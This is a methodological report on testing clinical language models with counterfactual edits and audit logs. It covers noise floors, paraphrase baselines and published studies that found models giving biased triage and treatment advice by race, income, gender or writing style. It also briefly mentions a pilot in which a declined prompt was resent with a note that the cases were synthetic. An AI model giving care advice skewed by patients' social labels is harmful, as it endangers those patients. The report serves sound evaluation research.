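# Counterfactual probing and audit trails for clinical suggestions made by large language models

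## What are counterfactual probes and audit trails for clinical language models?

In a counterfactual probe, a tester changes one chosen thing in a language model's input, reruns the model and compares the result with the original run. An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected record from which a reviewer can reconstruct what a system received, what it returned and what people did next. In medicine, both help people examine large language models' suggestions about diagnosis, triage and treatment. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, count at least 377 US health systems and providers that had piloted or adopted generative AI by May 2025, for uses from decision support to claims processing. They found no broadly adopted standard for recording each use of AI in care.

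### From prompt to suggestion

A large language model is a program that continues text. Clinical software builds its prompt from standing instructions, the patient's notes, perhaps a page of a guideline, and a question such as "Which antibiotic do you suggest?" The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every possible next token. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The word "doxycycline" appears in an answer because its tokens had a high enough probability at that point, given everything in the prompt.

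Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a model is choosing between only two drug names and doxycycline scores one point above clarithromycin, it picks doxycycline in about 73 percent of runs at a temperature of 1, about 88 percent at 0.5, and more than 99 percent at 0.2. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore return different drugs, and a tester who compares single runs can mistake chance for an effect.

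Medical facts reach a model's answer by two routes. One is parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and can state without being given a document. The other is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A sentence recommending doxycycline reads the same either way, which is one reason to want a test that can distinguish the two routes.

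### One patient, three probes

In this invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to a hospital with a cough and a fever. An X-ray confirms pneumonia, and the doctor judges it mild enough to treat at home. Her notes list a penicillin allergy and private health insurance. The model's prompt includes these details and guidance from NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England. NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)* lists amoxicillin, a penicillin, as the first choice for low-severity disease, and includes doxycycline and clarithromycin among the alternatives for people with a penicillin allergy. The model suggests doxycycline, 200 mg on the first day, then 100 mg once a day for four days.

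Now the tester changes "private insurance" to "uninsured" and runs the model again. The pneumonia is the same, so the treatment should be too. This is an invariance test, a probe whose change should not alter the suggestion. The tester needs to decide in advance which part of the output has to stay the same. A new sentence about the price of the tablets might help an uninsured patient, but a different drug, a lower dose or no antibiotic would be a failure.

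In the allergy probe, the tester deletes the line about penicillin, and the antibiotic may change, most likely to amoxicillin. This is a responsiveness test, a probe whose change should alter the suggestion in a direction stated beforehand. The antibiotic might not change, because deleting a fact is weaker than denying it. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) explains that removing "no chest pain" from a case makes the finding unavailable but does not assert that the patient has chest pain. Notes that omit allergies likewise leave open whether the patient has any, so doxycycline remains a defensible answer, as does asking the doctor about allergies. A sharper version of the probe replaces the allergy with "no known drug allergies". The guideline in the prompt then points to amoxicillin, and the tester can state that expectation before the run.

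Stating the expected change before the run guards against finding a pattern afterwards and calling it expected. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) did this for cancer cases. One entry in its catalogue of edits changes a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative (HER2 is a protein that certain cancer drugs target) and lists the drugs that must then drop out of the recommendation. The study also had a practical problem that applies to the pneumonia patient. Its software made edits by matching text patterns, and sometimes changed one section of a chart while other sections still implied the original fact. If an old letter in the patient's file mentions a rash after penicillin, deleting the allergy line makes the notes contradict themselves, and a model that still suggests doxycycline has arguably handled them well.

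The guideline probe replaces the guideline in the prompt with a different edition, and the expected result depends on how the editions differ. An earlier NICE edition gives the same drugs and doses for low-severity pneumonia, so for this patient that swap is an invariance test. The American editions differ on the length of treatment. The American Thoracic Society's *Treatment with Antibiotics and Steroids in Adults with Pneumonia* summarises an update that suggests fewer than five days of antibiotics, with a minimum of three, for outpatients who reach clinical stability, which is a change from 2019. A model that uses the supplied update should shorten the course if the patient is stable by then.

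The answer might also dispute the page, sometimes with reason. NEJM Clinician reported that the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), whose members had helped develop that update, did not endorse it. According to the abstract of the *Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) Position Statement* (2025), the society agreed with eight of the ten recommendations but objected to advice on antibiotics for some patients who test positive for a respiratory virus. If the invented patient had such a test result and a chronic illness, an answer that followed the new edition and one that flagged the dispute could both be sound. If the answer stayed the same and did not mention the new text, that would suggest the page had made no difference.

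### A change to the text and a change to the patient

Deleting the word "allergy" shows how the model responds to the changed text, but not what would happen to the woman. She is still allergic and could have a dangerous reaction to the amoxicillin that the model suggests after the edit. The tester therefore reads such outputs but never acts on them.

There is a subtler gap. A question such as "What if she had been uninsured?" can mean a different life, with different consequences along the way. She might have put off going to hospital and arrived sicker, with other vital signs and another X-ray. The probe changes one line and keeps the rest of her notes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built their definition of a fair prediction on the fuller kind of question. With A for a protected attribute such as race, X for the person's other observed attributes and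 Ŷ for the prediction, they require for every outcome y and every value a′ that the attribute could take that

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

The bracket means that the attribute takes that value in a causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables depend on which. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst first infers the person's unobserved background from the observed facts, then sets the attribute to its new value and recomputes everything downstream of it. The answer is only as reliable as the causal model, and Kusner and colleagues call specifying its equations a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who applies the definition has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge which are close to the actual world.

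A text probe avoids most of this, since the tester decides exactly which words change, but it supports a narrower conclusion that still needs careful interpretation. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit of this kind is a compound treatment, because it changes both the intended attribute and the wording that carries it. "Uninsured", "has no insurance" and "self-pay" express roughly the same fact in different tokens, and a model may return different answers to them. If it does, the effect of insurance status on the output is not one well-defined quantity.

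An edit can also change a case clinically in ways the tester did not intend. For example, swapping a patient's sex changes how likely some diseases are. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared models' triage recommendations with physicians', dealt with this by keeping only the cases in which the clinicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. This removed roughly 10 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the gender edit. Some of the changed verdicts may reflect ordinary disagreement among clinicians, but the share is large enough that testers should not assume an edit is clinically neutral.

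A probe also does not expose the model's reasoning. Liao and colleagues describe their audit as behavioural rather than introspective. It records whether the preferred diagnosis changes in a clinically coherent way when evidence is added or removed, and they make no claim about the hidden steps in between.

### Where the method comes from

Such experiments were done on physicians long before language models. In the best-known one, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999), 720 primary care doctors watched a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The actors wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts. The researchers combined six factors (race, sex, age, coronary risk, type of pain and stress-test result) into 144 versions of the case and assigned each doctor one version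 at random. The odds of referral for catheterization, a procedure for examining the heart's arteries, were 0.60 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 0.9). The odds ratio for women compared with men was also 0.60, with the same confidence interval.

Critics attacked the paper's statistics and interpretation. Penn LDI's *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs Controversy* reports the result as a 7 percent lower probability of referral for Black patients, driven mainly by fewer referrals of Black women. That sounds much milder than an odds ratio of 0.60, though both figures describe the same experiment. The choice of statistic can also mislead readers about the size of a bias found by probing a language model.

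Each doctor in Schulman's study saw one patient, so the study compared groups of doctors. With a language model, a tester can make a closer comparison by submitting both versions of the same patient in separate sessions, so that the second run carries no memory of the first. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested ChatGPT-4 and Bard in May 2023 on 19 vignettes from earlier studies of clinicians, varying gender, race and ethnicity, and socioeconomic status. On one vignette, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women but not for Black women or Hispanic patients of either sex. The researchers kept only the first response to each version, so any single difference could be due to chance.

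The terms for these tests come from research on language processing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted a software engineering method that checks a program only by its inputs and outputs. Their invariance tests make changes that should not alter the prediction. Their directional expectation tests, on which this report's responsiveness tests are modeled, make changes that should move the prediction a certain way. Both kinds require only an expected relation between two outputs, so they can be used in medicine even where experts disagree about the right answer for the original input, as they often do. The researchers found faults in products already on sale. Google's tool for rating the sentiment of text changed its rating in 20.8 percent of cases when they swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines. When they added an insult to the tweet, the tool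 rated the result as more positive in 34.6 percent of cases.

In the same year Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits that do change the correct answer. A model passes the resulting contrast set only if it answers every version correctly. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25 percent. Gardner and colleagues also noted that although failing a set reveals a fault, passing one cannot confirm that the model is right about all the nearby cases that nobody wrote. The same limit applies to clinical probes. A model that handles all three pneumonia probes correctly may still fail when the allergy is to doxycycline.

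Fairness research contributed a simplified counterfactual. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) swapped identity words, such as "gay" for "straight", and tested whether a classifier's output stayed the same. Its definition needs no causal model, but by the paper's own account the swaps reveal only a subset of the problems that the broader definition covers.

Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, applied these ideas to hospital notes. They altered the stated gender, age or ethnicity in 9,829 test notes and compared the predictions of three earlier language models, which output probabilities of death and of diagnoses instead of written advice. The three models scored within two points of one another on the standard measure of accuracy for predicting death. Yet one model's predicted risk of death depended strongly on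 the patient's stated age, while another's barely changed until the note said "over 90". A hospital could not have detected this difference from the accuracy scores alone.

### Why probes need records, and records need probes

Suppose the pneumonia patient returns a week later with a severe reaction to amoxicillin, which the model had suggested. A reviewer wants to know whether the allergy line was in the prompt. By now a nurse has corrected the chart, the hospital has loaded a new guideline and the vendor has updated the model, so a probe run on the current versions would test a different case. The reviewer needs the exact original input for replay, which means running a model again on the recorded input and settings, either unchanged or with one change. Existing hospital logs do not supply this. Noori and colleagues note that the audit logs of electronic health records timestamp activity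 in the record but do not capture the use of AI models. Their protocol, MedLog, creates an entry for each call to a model that includes the inputs and outputs.

Such an entry can show that the allergy was in the prompt and that the model still suggested amoxicillin, but not why. The guideline page may have reduced the allergy's influence on the suggestion, or the wording of the note may have been at fault. Only reruns with one of these changed can distinguish the two explanations. A real example comes from BEACON, a warning system in an intensive care unit in Bern. Its MedLog records showed that the predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results grew older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. To find out whether the age of the results itself lowered the prediction, someone would have to rerun the system on the same patients with only that input changed.

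A few further terms are standard equipment for reading such reruns, and the pneumonia case can illustrate each of them.

| Term | Meaning | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The share of paired runs in which the suggestion differs between the original and the changed input | The drug differs in 12 of 100 pairs after the insurance edit: 12 percent |
| Instability floor | The share of paired runs in which the suggestion differs although the input is identical | The drug differs in 9 of 100 pairs with no edit at all: 9 percent |
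| Benign edit | A rewording that keeps the meaning and serves as a comparison for the edit under test | "Allergic to penicillin" becomes "has a penicillin allergy" |
| Ablation | Removing a piece of the input to see what changes in the output | The tester takes the guideline out and leaves everything else |
| Citation correctness | The cited source supports the claim | The guideline does list doxycycline for penicillin allergy |
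| Citation faithfulness | The model used the cited source in producing the claim | The suggestion came from the guideline page, and not from parametric knowledge with a citation attached |

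## How can the effect of a changed input be told apart from noise?

In the pneumonia example, the suggested drug differed in 12 of 100 pairs when the tester changed the patient's insurance, and in 9 of 100 pairs when the tester changed nothing. Many of those 12 differences may therefore have nothing to do with insurance. They could come from chance variation between runs, or from sensitivity to wording, because a model may react to any edit of that size. Rerunning the identical prompt measures only the chance variation. To measure sensitivity to wording, the tester also needs a benign edit, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

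### Chance between runs

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a clinical model's actions change when its input stays the same. They used sixteen synthetic cases, some clear and some borderline. Their software took a model through each case in fixed steps: rate the urgency, order tests, read the results, decide on admission and intensive care, prescribe, and write up the visit. They ran every case ten times with the same text and scored six yes-or-no actions.

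Ten runs can be paired in 45 ways, which makes 4,320 comparisons over sixteen cases and six actions. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, an instability floor of 8.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.6 to 11.7). The disagreement rate was 2.2 percent for moving the patient to intensive care, 14.2 percent for admission and 17.9 percent for advising caution with a controlled substance. The prompt gave no criteria for that last action, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question.

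The disagreement behind the average was also uneven. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action, so the whole floor came from the other 21. In eleven of those, the model chose the action in 30 to 70 percent of runs.

The 8.7 percent floor is for a model labeled Claude Haiku 4.5 in its interface. Five other models, tested on the same cases, had floors ranging from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

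| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor after a majority vote of five runs | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.3% | no data |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | no data | no data |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 15.2% | 2.7% |

The steadiest and least steady models are the two smallest whose size is public, so size did not predict steadiness here, though six models are too few to establish a general rule. The four at the bottom of the table are also small open models that ran on a laptop's graphics card, and the researchers could neither verify the identity of the two Claude models nor see their settings. A tester has to measure the noise floor of any other system separately.

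Majority voting, in which the tester runs each case five times and keeps the most common answer, removed 39 percent of the noise floor for Claude Haiku 4.5 (interval 18 to 64 percent). It helps least in cases where the model is evenly split, which cause most of the noise. If a hospital's software queries the model only once per case, the stability of a five-run vote also doesn't measure the stability of the answers the hospital receives.

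Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, does not always remove the noise. It removed all disagreement in three of the four local models, but on a commercial server the open model gpt-oss-20b still gave different actions in 22 of 960 comparisons. This was partly because a server's arithmetic can vary with the other requests it is handling, a problem that also affects replay. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, measured the remaining noise by running 500 cases twice through Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0.

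Temperature 0 can also distort the effect under test. Suppose an edit moves the probability of admission from 0.49 to 0.51. A system that samples its answers would behave almost as before, but at temperature 0 the answer flips every time. An edit that moves the probability from 0.55 to 0.95 has a much larger effect, yet produces no flip at temperature 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise testers to use the deployed system's settings.

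Even when a model's output is perfectly repeatable, a change in its answer may come from the wording of the input rather than the detail being tested. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) switched off sampling so that it could attribute any shift in urgency to the social detail added to the case. But the detail came in a block headed "Additional Patient Context", which the original prompt lacked, so a shift could also come from the presence of the extra block. Putting a neutral sentence in the same block would help to separate the two effects.

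### Reading a flip rate against the floor

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the remainder the effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out what the remainder actually is. Take one patient and one yes-or-no action, such as admission. Let p₀ be the probability that the model recommends it on the original input and p₁ the probability on the changed input. With one run of each, the answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse. The expected flip rate is therefore

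d = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

Two runs on the same input differ in the same two ways, so the floors of the two versions are

f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀) and f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁)

The mean of these floors is p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁². Subtracting it from d leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is a perfect square, so

d = (f₀ + f₁)/2 + (p₁ − p₀)²

The flip rate equals the average floor plus the square of the effect, so a small effect is very hard to detect. Suppose that changing the insurance line raises the probability of admission from 0.30 to 0.40. The floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45, and the expected flip rate is 0.46. A ten-point increase in the probability of admission therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor.

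If the tester measures the floor on the original input alone, the flip rate can fall below it even when the edit has an effect. Suppose the same edit raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.80. The floor is then 0.42 for the original input and 0.32 for the edited one, and the expected flip rate is 0.38, below the original's floor. In general, the flip rate minus the original's floor is (p₁ − p₀)(1 − 2p₀), which is negative when an edit makes a likely action more likely or an unlikely one less likely.

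A flip rate within the floor therefore does not show that a model is fair, and a small excess over the floor can reflect a large effect. If the 9 percent in the pneumonia example were the average floor of both versions, and the tester had counted only whether the model chose doxycycline, the excess would equal the square of the shift in the probability of that choice. The extra three points would then correspond to a shift of about 17 percentage points in every case, since 0.17 squared is roughly 0.03. The extra points could also be noise, because 12 and 9 out of 100 could easily differ by chance.

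Bellibatlu and colleagues nearly misread the results of a pilot they ran. Describing a patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 actions compared with the reference description. Repeating the reference description changed 5 of 24, so the difference was not evidence of an effect. They then discovered that the model had declined one of the reference prompts, which had been resent with an explanation that the cases were synthetic. This meant that, for the prescribing actions, they had been comparing two differently worded prompts.

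### Sensitivity to any rewording

Yang and colleagues argue that editing an attribute always changes the wording too, so they tested how much a change in wording alone affects a model's answers. They used 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out any in which the patient's gender mattered clinically. In one version of each question, they swapped every gendered word. In the other, GPT-5.2 paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases after the gender swap and 14.1 percent after the paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase comparison, the changes after the gender swap could have been mistaken for an effect of gender.

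A larger model from the same family, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). It was steadier overall than the smaller model, but it responded slightly more to gender than to rewording, so it would be wrong to conclude from this experiment that gender has no effect.

The benign edit also has to be about as large as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5 to 60 percent, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on a question about self-care at home rose from 6 to 14 percent. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase that rewrote half the note would therefore make the swap look harmless.

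Comparing the two flip rates is still not enough if the tester runs each version once. Suppose a paraphrase leaves the probability of admission at 0.70 while the gender swap raises it to 0.80. By the formula above, the paraphrase flips 42 percent of pairs and the gender swap flips 38 percent, even though only the gender swap changed the probability. A tester needs to measure how far the model's probabilities moved, and in which direction.

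### Measures and significance tests

The flip rate requires only the model's answers, so it works on any system. It doesn't show which way answers changed, and it misses changes in probability that don't change the answer. If the model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and the tester reads only the most probable answer, the flip rate is zero.

Jensen-Shannon divergence detects such a shift. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With P for the model's probabilities over the possible answers on the original input, Q for those on the changed input and M for the average of the two,

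JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ Pₖ log₂(Pₖ/Mₖ) + ½ Σₖ Qₖ log₂(Qₖ/Mₖ)

For the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, the measure is about 0.02. This number means little by itself, so the tester calculates it for each case after the target edit and again after the benign edit, then checks whether the target edit gives a larger value on average. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this comparison reliably detected moderate effects, while tests on flip rates detected them barely more often than they raised false alarms. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide, and it works better for short fixed answers than for a paragraph of advice. If only the answers are available, the tester can run each version many times and estimate the probabilities from how often each answer appears.

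McNemar's test checks whether the edit shifts answers in one direction, which neither measure shows. It uses only the discordant pairs, meaning those in which the two versions received different answers. If the edit has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way.

Suppose a tester runs 200 patients once as insured and once as uninsured, and the admission advice differs in 20 pairs. In 15 of them the model recommends admitting only the insured version, and in 5 only the uninsured one. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.04). If the pairs had split 10 to 10, the flip rate would still have been 10 percent, but there would have been no sign that insurance pushed the advice either way. If just one of the 15 pairs had gone the other way, making the split 14 to 6, p would have risen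 to about 0.12.

This test remains valid with one run per version, even for a model that samples its answers. But it needs at least six discordant pairs to get p below 0.05, and with exactly six, all must go in the same direction. With four, the smallest possible p is 0.125. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that, at a noise floor of 8.7 percent, a test would need 289 cases for chance alone to produce an expected 25 discordant pairs. Their most stable action would need over a thousand.

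McNemar's test also cannot detect effects that cancel out, as when being uninsured makes admission more likely for some patients and less likely for others. And since the test addresses only chance, a 15 to 5 split could still come from the wording. If paraphrases of the insured version shift the advice towards sending patients home just as strongly, the tester has no grounds for attributing the split to insurance.

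### MedPerturb and Q-Pain, with a baseline added

Two published studies show how much a benign edit can change the reading of a probe. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. The part on gender and style used 100 cases, each in four edited versions: with the patient's gender swapped, with it removed, in hesitant language, and in "colorful" language full of exclamations. Models and students answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other resources. The study concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style than the students were.

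That conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original version predicts the answer to the edited one. A high value suggests stable decisions, but the measure also depends on how evenly the answers divide between yes and no. Of two readers who never change an answer, one who says yes to half the cases scores 1 bit and one who says yes to 2 percent scores 0.14 bits. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources, so their low scores may partly reflect how unevenly their answers were divided.

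Yang and colleagues repeated this part of the study on two Llama 3.1 models and added paraphrases of matching size. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models, and tightened the significance threshold to account for the number of tests. Five tests were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model, where it raised the flip rate on the question about managing at home by 17 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a detectable effect beyond that of rewording on either model.

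They also compared the edits' effects with chance variation alone, drawing ten answers for every prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling would produce, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Only two of those 14 could also be distinguished from the paraphrase. A tester who had measured only the instability floor would have reported the other 12 as real effects of gender or style. Yang and colleagues caution that the two checks use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two.

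The reanalysis weakens the claim that the Llama models respond to gender in particular. It does not show how models compare with people, because it included no human readers and left out two of the original four models, GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

In the older study, *Q-Pain*, Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) wrote fifty test cases in which a patient should receive pain medication. They presented each case with eight combinations of race and gender, including a matching first name. They ran GPT-2 and GPT-3 at temperature 0 and recorded the probability of the answer "No", a refusal of treatment. GPT-3's average was 26.6 percent for Black women and 24.8 percent for white men. They reported this difference and several others between groups as statistically significant.

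Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2. Five of the 28 possible comparisons between groups were significant, compared with seven in the original. For four of those five, paraphrasing one group's text also shifted the probability significantly. This casts doubt on those four results but is only weak evidence against them, because changing the group and paraphrasing the text could still have effects that differ in size or direction, and the analysis did not compare them directly.

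A second analysis estimated the shift due to race relative to a benign edit in GPT-2 and two newer Qwen3 models. One of its twelve tests was significant, for Asian compared with white patients on GPT-2, but that result disappeared when the benign edit was a matched paraphrase. However, the tests were one-sided and could detect only worse treatment of non-white patients. On GPT-2, the comparison of Black with white patients against the paraphrase gave a p of 0.999, which points to a shift in Black patients' favour that a two-sided test would have detected. Neither analysis reran GPT-3, so the original result for that model remains unchecked.

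### Objections to the paraphrase baseline

A paraphrase may change more than the wording. In one MedPerturb case, a 28-year-old writes a short message about arm pain that sometimes follows a sneeze. To match the length of the colorful version, the paraphrasing model added a statement that the pain was more of an ache than a sharp stab and a question about whether to treat it as urgent. A triage model that answered the paraphrase differently from the original could be responding sensibly to the new clinical information.

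This was an extreme case, since the colorful version was several times as long as the original. For the gender swap in the same case, the matched paraphrase changed only "somewhat" to "fairly". Still, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, no rewording of a clinical note is guaranteed to keep its meaning. Paraphrases that alter the note's meaning cause more changes than a benign edit would, so the test can miss a real effect of the target edit.

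There is also no single correct baseline. Yang and colleagues tried a second one, an added sentence about a family member coming along to the appointment. Colorful language had a significant effect on the larger model's answers about managing at home when compared with this baseline, but not when compared with the matched paraphrase. The gender edits had no significant effect compared with either. Bellibatlu and colleagues' software offers other controls, such as mentioning eye color or putting an invented nationality in place of race. A finding that holds against several baselines is more trustworthy than one that depends on which baseline is used, and testers should choose their baselines before seeing the results.

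The most serious difficulty is low statistical power, which means that a test has only a small chance of detecting a real effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an edit that raised the probability of an action by ten percentage points in every case. McNemar's test detected it 44 percent of the time with 100 cases and 94 percent with 300. When the edit raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected it only 5 percent of the time, even with 300 cases. The MedPerturb reanalysis had 100 cases, and many were uninformative. In the sampling check, the larger model's answers to the original and gender-swapped versions varied at all in only 7 to 21 cases, depending on the question. The reanalysis's null results are therefore compatible with modest effects of gender.

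The method can find small effects when it has enough data. Yang and colleagues applied it to 4,472 short biographies, asking Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, yet the underlying probabilities clearly shifted towards "nurse" for women. As a check that every tester could copy, they also swapped the gender in the medical cases and asked whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87 percent of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96 percent for the larger, so the edits were reaching the models and the tests could detect a strong effect.

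A result that matches the paraphrase baseline is not reassuring in itself. The smaller model in the MedQA experiment changed about one diagnosis in seven when someone reworded a single sentence. It may have no particular problem with gender, but its sensitivity to wording is a problem for a doctor who relies on it.

### Steps for a sound probe

The following procedure for an invariance test, such as the insurance edit, combines the reporting steps of Bellibatlu and colleagues with the guidance of Yang and colleagues. It adds a few precautions that follow from the problems above.

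1. Before running anything, choose the output to compare, such as the drug or the decision to admit. Define it precisely enough that two reviewers would score it alike, and decide how large a shift would matter clinically.
2. Have clinicians confirm that the edit should not change the right answer in each case, and drop the cases where they disagree.
3. Write the edit in more than one way, for example "uninsured" and "has no insurance". Prepare benign edits that change a similar number of tokens in the same part of the note, and have a clinician who does not know the purpose of the test check that they keep the meaning.
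4. Use the model version, temperature and standing instructions of the system in actual use, and keep everything outside the edit identical. If the model declines a prompt, do not reword it for one version only.
5. Run each version several times in separate sessions, mixing the versions in random order so that a change on the server does not fall on one of them alone. If the budget allows only one run per version, spend it on many cases and test only for an overall direction.
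6. Calculate the instability floor separately for each action and for both versions of the input.
7. Include an edit that ought to change the answer. If the answer does not move, find out why before interpreting any null result.
8. Count the discordant pairs in each direction and apply a two-sided McNemar test. Then test whether the target edit moves the model's probabilities further than the benign edit does, using Jensen-Shannon divergence or estimates from repeated runs, and adjust the threshold for the number of tests.
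9. Report the size and direction of the shift with a confidence interval, next to the floors and the result for the benign edit. If the interval still includes a shift large enough to matter, call the result inconclusive.

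## Does the suggestion stay the same when only irrelevant details change?

Invariance tests of clinical language models have used anything from six invented cases to more than a thousand, and their results disagree. Some found that a patient's income or housing changed the advice, while others found that race and sex made almost no difference. The studies also differ in which details they treated as irrelevant and what they compared each edited case with, and both choices affect how far a reader should trust the numbers.

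### Social labels in emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the best-known of these tests in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a statement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds and the same clinical details, and the models returned more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. TechTarget reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and that each case had 31 versions that gave the patient an identity and a control that gave none. The researchers compared the versions that gave an identity with both the control and a baseline derived from physicians, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

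The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups at roughly six to seven times the comparison rate. It also reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of statistical tests. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests. Prompting helped only in part. It reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67 percent of cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

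Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain differences like these. It can change individual answers, but it affects every label alike, so over 1,000 cases it should not favor rich patients over poor ones. This matters because neither Mount Sinai nor UCSF CODEX mentions rerunning identical prompts. The study's nine models, 1,000 cases and 32 versions make 288,000 combinations, with about six outputs for each, but those outputs could be repeats or answers to different questions.

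Wording is harder to rule out. The control has no identity label, so any difference between it and a labeled version combines the effect of the label's meaning with the effect of having a label. The income result is less affected by this problem because it compares two labeled versions.

Other researchers have run each prompt more than once. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 synthetic cases and gave each one to twelve models in a neutral form and with 33 descriptors, running every combination ten times. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, used 19 cases with 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each prompt 25 times.

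### Typing errors, tone and gender

Patients who write to a clinic also differ in how they spell and how worried they sound. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as MedPerturb, tested whether these differences change the advice. It used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, after leaving out conditions tied to one sex. Each text was edited in nine ways. Four were similar to MedPerturb's gender and style edits, and the other five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or changed all the text to lowercase or uppercase.

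GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller Llama model then coded each answer for the same three decisions as in MedPerturb: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed tests or other resources. The researchers also resampled answers to the unedited messages and reported only the change beyond what resampling alone produced.

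On managing at home, the gender swap changed the advice 7.8 percentage points more often than resampling did. Typing errors changed it 7.0 points more often, extra spaces 6.4 and colorful language 12.9. The margins of error are around three points for the first three edits and almost five for colorful language, so the gender swap had no clearly larger effect than typing errors on this question. On tests and other resources, the gap was wider, with 2.7 points for the gender swap, 0.9 for typing errors and 0.3 for extra spaces. The wider gap could be a response to gender in particular, but converting the text to lowercase gave 2.1 points, and the researchers tested each edit only against the baseline.

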